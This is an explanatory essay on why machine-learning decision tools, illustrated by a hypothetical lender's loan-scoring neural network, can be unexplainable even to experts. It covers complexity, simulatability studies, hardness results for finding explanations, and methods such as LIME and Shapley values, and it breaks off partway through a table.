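# Tool opacity: why AI decision systems can be unexplainable even to experts

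## What makes an AI decision tool opaque?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a scan or a benefit. Much of that software uses machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of following one written by a programmer. A person who gets a bad result from such a system often can't learn why. The organisation may be keeping its reasons secret, or the reasons may be recorded in a form that only a specialist could read. Tool opacity is a third obstacle, which comes from the properties of the decision tool itself. Because of it, even an expert with full access to the system may be unable to explain the result.

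An AI decision tool can be opaque because its model is too complex for anyone to follow, because a rule it uses is easy to read but still makes no sense, or because the system changes and people's earlier understanding of it no longer holds.

### From past loans to a decision

A hypothetical lender wants to automate its decisions on personal loans. It has records of 100,000 past loans, showing whether each borrower repaid or defaulted, along with 20 facts from each borrower's application, such as income, length of employment, existing debt and number of missed payments. Each of these facts is a feature, meaning a single input to a model. All 20 have a plain meaning, which is realistic. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) points out that experts usually craft the features by hand in fields such as credit.

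The model is the formula that turns those 20 features into a number. The simplest one the lender could use starts from a weighted sum:

sum = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The x's are the applicant's features. The w's and b are parameters, numbers inside the model that are set during training, not chosen by a programmer. A standard curve converts the sum into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, which the lender reads as the applicant's chance of default.

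The training program starts with arbitrary parameter values, calculates scores for the past borrowers, measures how far those scores are from the actual outcomes, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops shrinking.

Someone at the lender has to turn scores into decisions by choosing a cut-off, say 8 per cent, and the system then declines every applicant who scores above it. The cut-off is easy to explain because it reflects how many bad loans the lender thinks it can afford. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, stresses that many aspects of a tool's design, function and use can be explained in this way even when the model itself can't, and that explaining them can serve many of the traditional purposes of explanation.

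Suppose the lender's data scientists find that a neural network predicts defaults better than the weighted sum does. A neural network is a large number of weighted sums feeding into one another, with a simple non-linear step (one that puts a bend in a straight line) between them. A modest one for this job might have 20 inputs, two middle layers of 100 units each, and a single output. Each unit has one weight for every number coming into it, plus a constant. That makes 2,100 parameters for the first middle layer, 10,100 for the second and 101 for the output. This network, though tiny by the standards of the field, has 12,301 parameters in total, compared with 21 for the weighted sum.

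The lender switches to the network. An applicant scores 9.1 per cent, the system declines her, and she asks why.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Whether an AI decision tool is opaque depends partly on who is trying to understand it. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys built this into the definition that most later literature starts from. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it matters to knowing how the result came about or whether to believe it. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

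Missing a single relevant element is enough to make a tool opaque to someone, but which elements are relevant can vary from person to person. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to need. At the lender, a call-centre worker who sees only the word "declined" misses nearly everything, while the data scientist who trained the network misses much less and may learn more within days.

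Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, thought most of them involved computations too fast and complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce or understand in practice. This attributes opacity to human limits. Alvarado (2021) objects in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that these limits can't explain all opacity, because some of it, particularly in simulations and machine learning, neither arises from them nor varies with them. Humphreys' own paper gives this objection some support. He allows that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear, though only the scientists' method would have changed and not their brains.

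Some of this dispute is only about whether to attribute the problem to the tool or to the person. A set of 12,301 interacting parameters is too large only relative to something like human memory, so one can attribute the difficulty to either the number of parameters or the limits of memory. The idea of tool opacity attributes it to the tool by assuming that the person is as good an expert as there is and has full information about the tool.

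### Why publishing the source code doesn't settle it

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* gives the best-known classification of the causes of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how machines optimise and how people reason. This mismatch arises because training adjusts a formula across a great many dimensions at once, whereas people reason with a handful of factors and want each one to mean something.

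*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still draws on this scheme for military AI, and adds that machine learning will often bring opacity "in principle" as well, because the systems form models of the patterns in data. Langer and König (2021), who write about algorithms in personnel management, call the mismatch "system-based opacity". A philosophy blog post, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, objects that Burrell never defines opacity, and reads the mismatch as a variant of Humphreys' notion. That seems right, though regulators can also use Burrell's categories to decide where to intervene.

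One source of opacity is secrecy, and Selbst and Barocas distinguish two forms of it. The declined applicant may not know that an automated system exists, or she may know that it exists but not how it works. Firms may keep quiet to protect a trade secret, or because they fear that applicants who know the details will game the system. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons if it wanted to. The paper calls this shallow opacity and treats it as a matter of power, which any use of data science can involve. A court or a legislature can end it by ordering disclosure.

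Suppose a lender publishes its source code, which is a common demand. Selbst and Barocas mention a draft New York City law that focused on source code, before the city settled for a task force with a wider brief. Publishing the code removes the secrecy, and an applicant who can't read it can make up for her lack of expertise by hiring an engineer who can.

The engineer finds a few hundred lines of code that load the loan records, set up the network and run the correction loop. None of them contains a rule about income or missed payments, because nobody at the lender wrote one. The code produces a rule from the records it is given. With hospital records, much the same code would produce a rule about patients.

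So he asks for the parameters and the training data too, and the lender provides them. Now he can run the network on the applicant's details and get 9.1 per cent. He can also raise her income by a thousand pounds and run it again. But he can't look through the 12,301 parameters and tell her what rule the network follows. No single parameter represents the importance of income. Income enters through 100 different weights in the first middle layer, and each weight's effect on the score depends on the other 19 features and on the parameters in later layers.

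*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a study of how victims of AI accidents could prove their case, lists a system's source code, architecture, trained parameters, and the data used for training, validation and testing. Even the system's creators, who have access to all of these, find it difficult or impossible to understand how they combine to produce a decision. Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, similarly writes that experts can explain a program that is merely complicated, and that an order to produce information can overcome the secrecy of a proprietary one. But deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) may be "naturally opaque", with no explanation that humans can comprehend.

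"Impossible" is probably too strong as a general rule. The engineer learned something when he changed the income and ran the network again, and there are cleverer methods to try. The lender's example supports the more modest conclusion that disclosure and training do not by themselves yield an answer.

It can be hard to tell from outside a company which kind of opacity is involved. A London School of Economics blog post quotes the chief executive of Affirm, then a lending startup, on why the firm had made a particular loan: "I wouldn't know. Our math model says [the borrower's] OK." The company's data scientists may have been able to explain the decision even though the chief executive couldn't. It would be a case of tool opacity only if they couldn't explain it either.

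### Inscrutability, non-intuitiveness, dynamism

Selbst and Barocas adapted Burrell's scheme and argued that secrecy and the need for expertise are old complaints that have little to do with machine learning itself. For example, a committee of human loan officers can hide its reasons, and tax law takes years to learn. They also use "opacity" only for secrecy about how a known system works, which is narrower than most writers' usage and often causes confusion. Their main contribution was to separate two problems that people had conflated within the mismatch Burrell described. People may be unable to understand a model even when they can inspect it, or they may understand it but find that it relies on statistical relationships that don't make intuitive sense.

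Inscrutability and non-intuitiveness need different remedies. A sensible description of a model's rules addresses inscrutability, but to address non-intuitiveness someone has to explain why the rules are what they are, and no description of the model can do that, however clear. Suppose the engineer reduced the lender's network to a one-line rule that tied default to a feature nobody would have connected with debt. He could apply the rule in his head but still couldn't tell the applicant why it holds. The original weighted sum could have the same problem, even though it has only 21 parameters and nothing is hidden.

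Neither Burrell's categories nor this refinement accounts for change over time. The engineer studied the network as it was when he received it. If the lender retrains it every month on the latest repayments, the parameters he studied may be replaced before he has written up his findings. The Eticas Foundation lists this difficulty separately from complexity and opacity, noting that a machine-learning system may change its internal logic as it takes in new data in real time. It also quotes the researcher Nick Seaver, who describes algorithmic systems as large and networked rather than self-contained, with "hundreds of hands reaching into them" to adjust and swap out parts. Many systems are more stable. In a locked system, the parameters stay fixed in use until the provider releases a new version.

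The t in Humphreys' definition already allows for this, since a person can know a process at one time and not at the next. Still, dynamism fits a little awkwardly with the other two. An expert can reread a weighted sum every month without much trouble, so change is mainly a problem when the model was already hard to understand, or when people had learned from experience what to expect of the old version.

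In a sentence each, then, the sources of tool opacity are these:

- Inscrutability: the rules of a model are so many, complex and interdependent that people cannot follow them.
- Non-intuitiveness: people can read a model's rule, but nobody can give a sensible account of why it should hold.
- Dynamism: the system changes after deployment, through learning or updates, so an understanding of it goes out of date.

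The term "tool opacity" is less established than the concepts it covers, and has no known originator. Strandburg writes of "decision tool inscrutability", and Langer and König's "system-based opacity" is close to a synonym. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) uses the exact phrase "tool opacity" in an unrelated sense, to refer to software tools so thinly documented that AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs) have trouble using them.

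### Longer lists, and other people's purposes

*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) gives a finer classification, collecting eight sources of opacity from earlier work and sorting them into three groups. Architectural opacity comes from the structure of the system, analytical opacity from the lack of something needed to analyse it, and socio-technical opacity from the social arrangements around it. All eight sources could be present at the lender.

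| Group | Source | How it might look at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | 12,301 parameters interact |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | Units in the middle layers respond to blends of features that match no human concept |
| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | The applicant can't read code |
| Analytical | Missing tools | Nobody has written software for analysing this kind of network |
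| Analytical | Lacking resources | A proper analysis costs more than the loan |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | The data scientists rely on a code library that other people wrote and they can't assess |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | The last person who understood the old loan database has retired |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | The lender treats the model as a trade secret |

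The list is long because different causes of opacity need different remedies. Documentation prevents lost knowledge, but overcoming concealment takes laws, reverse engineering or a whistle-blower. Mann and colleagues suggest asking first about concealment, and then whether the system is opaque to the relevant experts as well as to laypeople. If it is, the likely causes are complexity, foreign representation and epistemic dependence.

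Tool opacity overlaps mostly with the architectural group. Mann and colleagues concede that complexity could also be classed as analytical, since it frustrates people only because of their cognitive limits, which is the bookkeeping problem again. Dynamism is not on their list. They discuss non-intuitiveness only as "link opacity", where it is unclear how a model bears on the real phenomenon, and leave it out of the eight because they think it follows from complexity and foreign representation together. The engineer's one-line rule suggests otherwise, since it is short and uses familiar terms, yet its connection with default is still unclear.

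In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine distinguish link opacity from access opacity, where people can't get at the elements that explain how the system works, and from semantic opacity, where they can't attach a meaning to what the system has stored or to the steps of its calculation. They hold that none of the three is necessary or sufficient for another. They also insist that access means access to something in particular. An outsider might understand the training procedure but not know what was in the training data or how the trained model works.

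Facchini and Termine's larger complaint is with a "received view" among computer scientists that opacity is built into some kinds of model and absent from others. On that view, neural networks are black boxes and decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) are transparent. Facchini and Termine reply that opacity depends on what the user wants to know. Researchers who model human vision find neural networks *more* transparent than rule-based models, because a network can show how something built a bit like a brain might produce sight. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease will find the network and the decision tree equally opaque, since neither helps explain the mechanism.

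Whether a tool is opaque to an expert with full access depends on what the expert wants to know, so opacity is not a fixed property of the machine. An engineer checking that the lender's software runs without errors may find the network clear. The same file of numbers is opaque to the applicant's engineer, who wants to know why the applicant scored 9.1 per cent and whether the reason is any good.

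## When is a model too complex for an expert to follow?

An engineer working for a loan applicant could have every number in the lender's neural network and still be unable to say what rule it follows. This is inscrutability, which Selbst and Barocas attribute to the complexity, number and interdependence of a model's rules. Interdependence is probably the main cause. A telephone directory has many entries, but it is easy to understand because each entry makes sense without the others.

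### Four properties

Selbst and Barocas link complexity to four mathematical properties of a model. Linearity, monotonicity and continuity make a model easier to follow, and high dimensionality makes it harder.

In a linear model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. The lender's original weighted sum works this way. If the weight on missed payments is 0.4, each missed payment adds 0.4 to the sum, whether it is the applicant's first or her sixth, so anyone who knows the effect of one can work out the effect of five. In the neural network, the first missed payment might add almost nothing and the third a great deal, and both amounts might be different for someone with a high income. (The curve that turns the weighted sum into a percentage also bends, so the final score isn't strictly linear. But the curve is the same for everybody, and people only have to learn it once.)

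A relationship is monotonic if it only goes in one direction. For example, a higher income might always lower the score, though by varying amounts. An applicant then knows at least whether a change in her income will raise or lower her score. Suppose instead that the score falls over her first ten years in a job, rises over the next five, and then falls again. There might be a good reason for that, but nobody would guess the pattern from a handful of cases.

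Continuity means that small changes in an input produce small changes in the output. Decision trees lack this property. If a tree splits applicants at an income of £30,000, one extra pound could change an applicant's output from 11 per cent to 6 per cent. The lender's network has no such jumps, because it consists only of weighted sums and bends, which are both continuous. On this one measure, it is easier to follow than a tree.

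Dimensionality is the number of features in the model. The engineer can draw the effect of one feature on the score as a curve, and the effect of two as a surface, but he can't draw the effect of all 20. He can plot income against the score with the other 19 features held at the applicant's values, but that plot may be wrong for the next applicant. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and in a neural network the features in any of these might interact.

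A model becomes hard to follow when it has many dimensions and their effects depend on one another. No single property is enough. The weighted sum also has 20 dimensions but is easy to follow, and even a wildly irregular model with one feature could be plotted on a sheet of graph paper. If all 20 features were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applicants. The weighted sum covers all of them with 21 numbers, each of which has the same effect for everyone. But someone who has studied the network's scores for a thousand applicants may still be wrong about the next one. Mann and colleagues similarly distinguish systems that are complex because they have many parts from systems that are complex because the parts affect one another.

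### Could a person run the model by hand?

All four properties affect how easily a person can work out in practice what a model will output for a given input, which is usually called simulatability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes it as being able to take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when it is too complex for people to do this. They also allow for partial simulation, where a person can't reproduce the whole model but knows how the output responds to some of the inputs.

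For the weighted sum, the test takes 20 multiplications, 20 additions and one reading from the curve. Anyone with a calculator could do it in a few minutes.

Suppose the lender cuts each of the network's middle layers from 100 units to 64 to make the network easier to follow. That leaves 1,344 parameters going into the first middle layer, 4,160 into the second and 65 into the output, for a total of 5,569. Scoring one applicant now takes 5,440 multiplications and as many additions. At five seconds per operation, the engineer would need about 15 hours to calculate by hand a score that a computer would produce immediately.

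Many lenders would use a collection of decision trees instead and add up their results. A tree with up to six yes-or-no questions in a row has up to 64 end points, or leaves, and each leaf is a rule, such as "if income is above £30,000, there are no missed payments, and so on, subtract 0.02". With 500 such trees, there are up to 32,000 rules. Each applicant follows only one path through each tree, so scoring one applicant takes at most 3,000 questions. Lipton points out that simulatability could refer to the total size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction, and that in trees the total size can grow much faster. The engineer could get through 3,000 questions in a day, but he would then know only how the trees scored this applicant, not how they would score anyone else.

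Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable. A long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers who want readable trees have to keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models meant to be readable, does this by limiting the depth of its trees.

Large language models are at the other end of the scale. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters. Someone reading out one parameter a second would need an hour and a half for the lender's smaller network and almost 32,000 years for Kimi K2.

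*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of how well people could work out a model's output by hand. It used 1,000 people recruited online and artificial data with no more than five features. Participants followed a diagram for a decision tree and filled in a worksheet of multiplications and additions for the other models. The answer was always yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. Of the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried, 717 (77 per cent) got the right output for a tree, 592 (64 per cent) for a weighted sum like the lender's, and 556 (60 per cent) for a neural network, even though the networks had only three units in a middle layer.

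Slack and colleagues then changed one input slightly and asked participants for the new output, without giving them a fresh worksheet. Results for the trees and weighted sums hardly changed. For the networks, only 499 people were right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some participants had needed more than half an hour to run a network once. The paper suggests that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. This is tentative because the only models of that size in the study were neural networks, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of model type.

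Even a linear model, which just adds up weighted features, can be too complex for people to follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to guess what prices a linear model would predict for New York apartments. Some people saw a version with two features and others a version with eight, and only some in each group saw the weights. Both versions gave the same predictions for every apartment in the test. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed best. People who saw the eight-feature model with its weights guessed worst, and did worse even than those who saw no weights, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. That difference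 almost disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out the odd layout, so the weights had probably distracted people from it.

Both experiments used laypeople, and a data scientist would surely do better with eight weights. But expertise doesn't reduce the number of steps in a calculation that takes 10,880 arithmetic operations.

Selbst and Barocas call simulation a "remarkably flat" notion of understanding, and they treat it as a minimum because it leaves out why the model behaves as it does. An engineer who spent 15 hours on the arithmetic could show every step behind the applicant's score of 9.1 per cent, but he couldn't tell her which facts about her mattered, or whether a different job would have helped. This is inference opacity, which means that experts cannot say why a model gives a certain output for a certain input. An organisation can use a computer to simulate any model the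 computer can run, but it still lacks an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind.

### Unreadable inputs, outputs and steps in between

So far, the features in the lender's model and its output, a percentage chance of default, have all had plain meanings. Lipton treats this as a separate requirement, decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation must make intuitive sense on its own. A model can fail this requirement at any step from the application form to the decision.

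A model can be too complex to follow because of its inputs. Suppose a lender buys access to applicants' bank transactions, and a program turns them into 3,000 derived features, such as the ratio of weekend to weekday card spending over the last 90 days, divided by its own average. Even if the lender combined these features in a weighted sum, which is usually easy to read, nobody would be able to follow the model. Lipton notes that heavily engineered or anonymous features rule out decomposability, which requires each part of a model to have an intuitive explanation. He also warns that weights can mislead even when the features are familiar. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

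The output can also be hard to interpret. Someone can check a prediction of a "9.1 per cent chance of default" against later repayments. If the lender bought a fraud detector that scored the applicant 0.73 for "unusualness", it would be much harder to say what the number measured, let alone why it was high.

A model's intermediate steps can also be hard to follow. Mann and colleagues' category of foreign representation covers two situations. Sometimes a network has learned a concept that people share, such as "tree", but has spread it across many units, so only the form is unfamiliar. In other cases the content is unfamiliar too. Some image classifiers respond to faint patterns that mean nothing to a person and can't be translated into existing words. Selbst and Barocas acknowledge this wider sense of inscrutability but mostly leave it aside because credit features are usually handmade. That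 reasoning is fair for the inputs but doesn't extend to the middle layers of a neural network, which form their own combinations of whatever features they receive.

Burrell's 2016 paper works through two small systems as examples, one of which is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Most people, if asked how to tell a 7 from an 8, would mention a horizontal bar, a diagonal line or a pair of closed loops. Burrell displays the areas of the image that each unit in the network's middle layer responds to, and they don't correspond to any of these features. The network classifies digits well, but it doesn't divide the task into parts that a person would recognise.

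Her other case is a spam filter, a simpler model with no middle layers. It gives each ordinary word a weight and combines the weights of the words in a message, ignoring their order. Burrell tries it on a "Nigerian prince" email, in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for help. A human reader recognises the story, but the filter reaches its result from many separate weights, a lot of them on words that are innocent on their own. Even when the words and their weights are readable, the sum of a few hundred weights can fail to amount to a reason. One could list the words with the largest weights as the reason, but Burrell thinks such an account is incomplete at best and may reassure people that they understand something when they don't.

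### What a computer could find out on a person's behalf

The limits described so far are those of human memory and patience. Computers don't share them, so a computer could perhaps search the lender's network for a short, exact reason for the decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard that search is for different kinds of model.

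The central concept is a sufficient reason, a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the rest of her application contains. For example, a simple scorecard might have five yes-or-no questions. It gives 4 points for a recent missed payment, 3 for high debt, 2 for a new job, 1 for renting and 1 for having no savings, and the lender declines anyone with 6 points or more. An applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a new job has 9 points. The missed payment and the debt already make 7, so those two facts are a sufficient reason for declining her. No single answer scores 6 points, so there is no shorter reason. Short reasons are the useful ones, because a list of all 20 facts on a longer form would also be a sufficient reason but wouldn't tell the applicant which facts mattered.

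For a weighted sum, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy. A program ranks the facts by how strongly they count towards the decision, then takes them from the top until they guarantee it. The running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

For a decision tree, the same task is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. P is the class that a computer can *solve* in polynomial time. If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, then no polynomial-time method can solve every case of an NP-complete problem. Trees have a reputation for being readable, and the path that an applicant takes through one does give a sufficient reason immediately,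 with at most six facts if the tree is six questions deep. A program can then quickly drop any unnecessary facts. The hard part is making sure that no other combination of facts gives a shorter reason.

For a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is hard. To confirm that the applicant's missed payments and debt were enough to get her rejected, a program has to check that no combination of the other 18 features would have got her approved. Finding the smallest reason puts one search inside another, because the program has to determine whether some small set of facts leads to the same decision however the rest are filled in. Barceló and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger.

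They also ask other questions about a decision. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to groups of trees that vote. In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time. The class #P is the counterpart of NP for counting solutions, and coNP is the counterpart for showing that no solution exists.

| Question about one decision | Weighted sum | One decision tree | Many trees voting | Neural network |
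|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these facts enough to guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| With these facts fixed, how many of the possible applicants get it? | #P-complete | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

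If P differs from NP, no fast method works for every neural network. Concluding that finding the smallest reason is strictly harder for networks than for trees also requires assuming that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP. Both assumptions are unproved.

The table broadly supports the common view that weighted sums and single trees are easier to explain than neural networks, but it doesn't produce a single ranking. The counting question is easier for a tree than for a weighted sum, but the smallest reason is easier to find for a weighted sum. Counting is less of a problem for weighted sums than it looks, because fast methods can approximate the right number as closely as needed. Depth also seems to matter. Under a further unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest reversing change is harder to find in certain networks with 36 layers than in similar ones with 6.

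Shrinking the lender's 500 trees doesn't solve the problem, since Bassan, Amir and colleagues prove that it stays hard even when each tree has a small fixed size. Having fewer trees does help, and with only a handful of them several of these questions become easy again. But combining just two weighted sums is enough to make the questions hard. So a lender that combined the verdicts of two readable scorecards could, in the worst case, have a system whose decisions are hard to explain.

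### Looser reasons, and reasons for the whole model

An exact sufficient reason has to hold for every conceivable applicant, including combinations of facts that never occur, so it can easily include most of the form. A looser version, which might be shorter, only requires that the stated facts lead to the same decision with high probability, say 90 per cent.

The looser definition makes the search harder in one respect. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports earlier work showing that finding a reason with no superfluous facts is then NP-hard, even for a single decision tree, because adding a true fact can weaken a reason. For example, the lender might decline 95 per cent of people with three missed payments, but only 70 per cent of those who also have a high income. "Three missed payments" would then pass the 90 per cent test, but "three missed payments and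 a high income" would fail it. A program that starts from the full form and drops one fact at a time therefore can't treat a failed test as a signal to stop, because dropping another fact might produce a reason that passes.

Bassan, Huang and Katz also show that explaining a model as a whole can be easier than explaining a single decision. They look for features that settle applications on average across a fixed set of past data, rather than the facts that settled one person's application. A program can find a set of such features, with none superfluous, in polynomial time, even for a neural network. It can also find a set whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest possible. They prove that no comparable guarantee is available for single decisions, assuming again that P differs from NP.

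*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) finds that for linear models, the smallest set of features for the whole model is harder to identify than the smallest set for one decision. This seems to conflict with the 2026 result, but the two are compatible because they use different definitions. The 2024 paper requires the chosen features to fix the outcome for every possible input, while the 2026 result averages over actual records. I think the averaged version is closer to what an auditor would want. It does little for the applicant, because knowing that the network mostly relies on eight of its 20 features doesn't tell her why it gave her 9.1 per cent.

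### Hard in the worst case

These hardness results all concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They show that no fast method works on *every* neural network. The proofs rely on being able to build a neural network that mimics any logical circuit, and so contains any logic puzzle. A method that could explain every network quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The lender's network was trained on repayment records, not designed as a puzzle. It may be much easier to explain than the worst case, but the theorems don't settle this.

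They also describe how the work grows as models get larger, and the lender's model is small. If its 20 features were all yes-or-no questions, an ordinary laptop could run the network on all 1,048,576 possible applicants, store the answers and search them for the smallest reason. With 100 such features, the list would have about 10³⁰ entries, too many to compute or store. Even then, other methods may work for a given network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), for example, merges units that behave alike to get a smaller network whose range of possible outputs always includes the original's output. Any reason that a program can prove for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original.

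A larger gap between these theorems and inscrutability is that the theorems measure how long a computer needs to find a reason, whereas inscrutability is about what people can follow. Difficulty in one sense doesn't imply difficulty in the other. A weighted sum of 3,000 derived features is easy for a computer in nearly every row of the table, but no one can read it. Conversely, a computer might take a month to find that two facts were enough to get the applicant declined, but she would understand the answer in seconds. Barceló and colleagues recognize this distinction, and present their work as a comparison between a formal notion and popular beliefs about a subjective one.

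### Does a short explanation have to leave something out?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues for a limit that doesn't depend on computing time. He concludes that for some decisions of advanced AI systems, no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. His example is an imaginary neural network that approves mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. A complete explanation would list all 100 facts and all the weights, which would just be a copy of the network. An explanation that mentioned only the one or two most important facts would be useful but inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy thinks rewriting the network as an enormous tree of "if" statements wouldn't help, because people could read the statements without understanding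 the whole.

He supports this with a counting argument from data compression theory. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can give every string its own shorter version. If an explanation is a compressed description of a model and its data, some models and decisions have no explanation shorter than themselves.

The mathematics is right, but it only shows that *some* descriptions are incompressible, and the lender's network is unlikely to be a typical case. With 20 yes-or-no features, an arbitrary lending policy would be a list of 1,048,576 verdicts, one binary digit each. The network's 5,569 parameters, stored in the usual way at 32 binary digits each, take up 178,208 digits. The network's policy therefore already has a description about a sixth as long as the full list, and almost no arbitrary policy has one that short. Some of those digits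 are also redundant, since swapping any two units in a middle layer, along with their connections, leaves every decision the same. The counting argument doesn't show how much further the description could shrink, or whether it could fit on a page.

Another weakness of the mortgage example is the assumption that an explanation of one decision has to account for everything that went into the calculation. An explanation can be exact if it gives only a sufficient reason, meaning a set of facts that guarantees the decision. If a missed payment and high debt guarantee that an applicant will be declined, telling her so is short and accurate, even though other facts also went into her score. This explanation leaves out how the network reached the score and how it treats other applicants, which an auditor might badly need to know. Some decisions may also have no short sufficient reason, because the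 applicant was close to the cut-off and a dozen facts each affected her score a little. Yampolskiy's dilemma does apply to those decisions, since the lender has to choose between listing all dozen facts and giving her a few that don't guarantee the decision.

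## How much of a complex model can experts recover?

The applicant's engineer can't understand the network by reading its 5,569 parameters, but he can run it as often as he likes, altering the application to see how the score changes. Most explanation methods do this systematically and fit a simpler model to the results. A newer line of research examines the network's internals for parts with recognisable functions. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it.

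### Explaining one decision from the outside

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, and it is usually an approximation. One popular method, LIME, builds a local surrogate, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes as a simple model that captures the complex model's behaviour near a single case.

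For the applicant who scored 9.1 per cent, LIME might make 5,000 altered copies of her application, each with a few features changed, and run the network on all of them. It then looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, and L measures how far g's scores are from f's across the copies. π gives more weight to copies that resemble the real application, and Ω penalises the use of many features. The engineer can easily read the result, which might be that, near the real application, each missed payment adds 1.5 percentage points and each extra £1,000 of income subtracts 0.4.

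Someone has to decide what counts as "near", though. If the network's score falls steeply up to an income of £30,000 and then levels off, a narrow neighbourhood around £29,000 gives income a large weight and a wide one gives it a smaller weight. Both are correct slopes of the same curve, measured over different distances. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes a three-way trade-off between the surrogate's simplicity, the size of the region it covers and its accuracy there.

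A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the application that would have reversed the decision, ideally the smallest one. The engineer can use the surrogate to find a candidate. The applicant needs to lose 1.1 points to reach the cut-off of 8 per cent, and at 0.4 points per £1,000 that takes £2,750 of extra income. The engineer can then run the network with the higher income. If it returns 7.9, he knows that the extra income would have reversed the real model's decision. If it returns 8.4, he knows that the surrogate is unreliable even for a change of £2,750 in her income.

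Counterfactuals therefore avoid the problem of approximation, but each one covers very little. Paying off some debt or staying longer in her job might also have got her the loan, so the engineer has to choose which change to report.

### Two rules with the same Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) drew on earlier uses of them in machine learning to develop a widely used version called SHAP. It takes the gap between an applicant's score and a baseline score and divides it among her features.

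The difficulty is that a feature's contribution depends on which other features are already in play. The method deals with this by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. M is the number of features, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

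Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. They prove that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a good argument for Shapley values over other numbers of the same kind, but it doesn't show that one number per feature is enough to explain a complex model.

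A case with two conditions shows that it may not be. Suppose the conditions are an income above £30,000 and a clean payment record. A strict rule approves people only if both conditions hold, and a lenient rule approves them if either holds. The applicant meets both, so both rules approve her. The baseline is somebody who meets neither, whom both rules decline. Counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the contributions are:

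| Order of adding | Strict rule: income | Strict rule: record | Lenient rule: income | Lenient rule: record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
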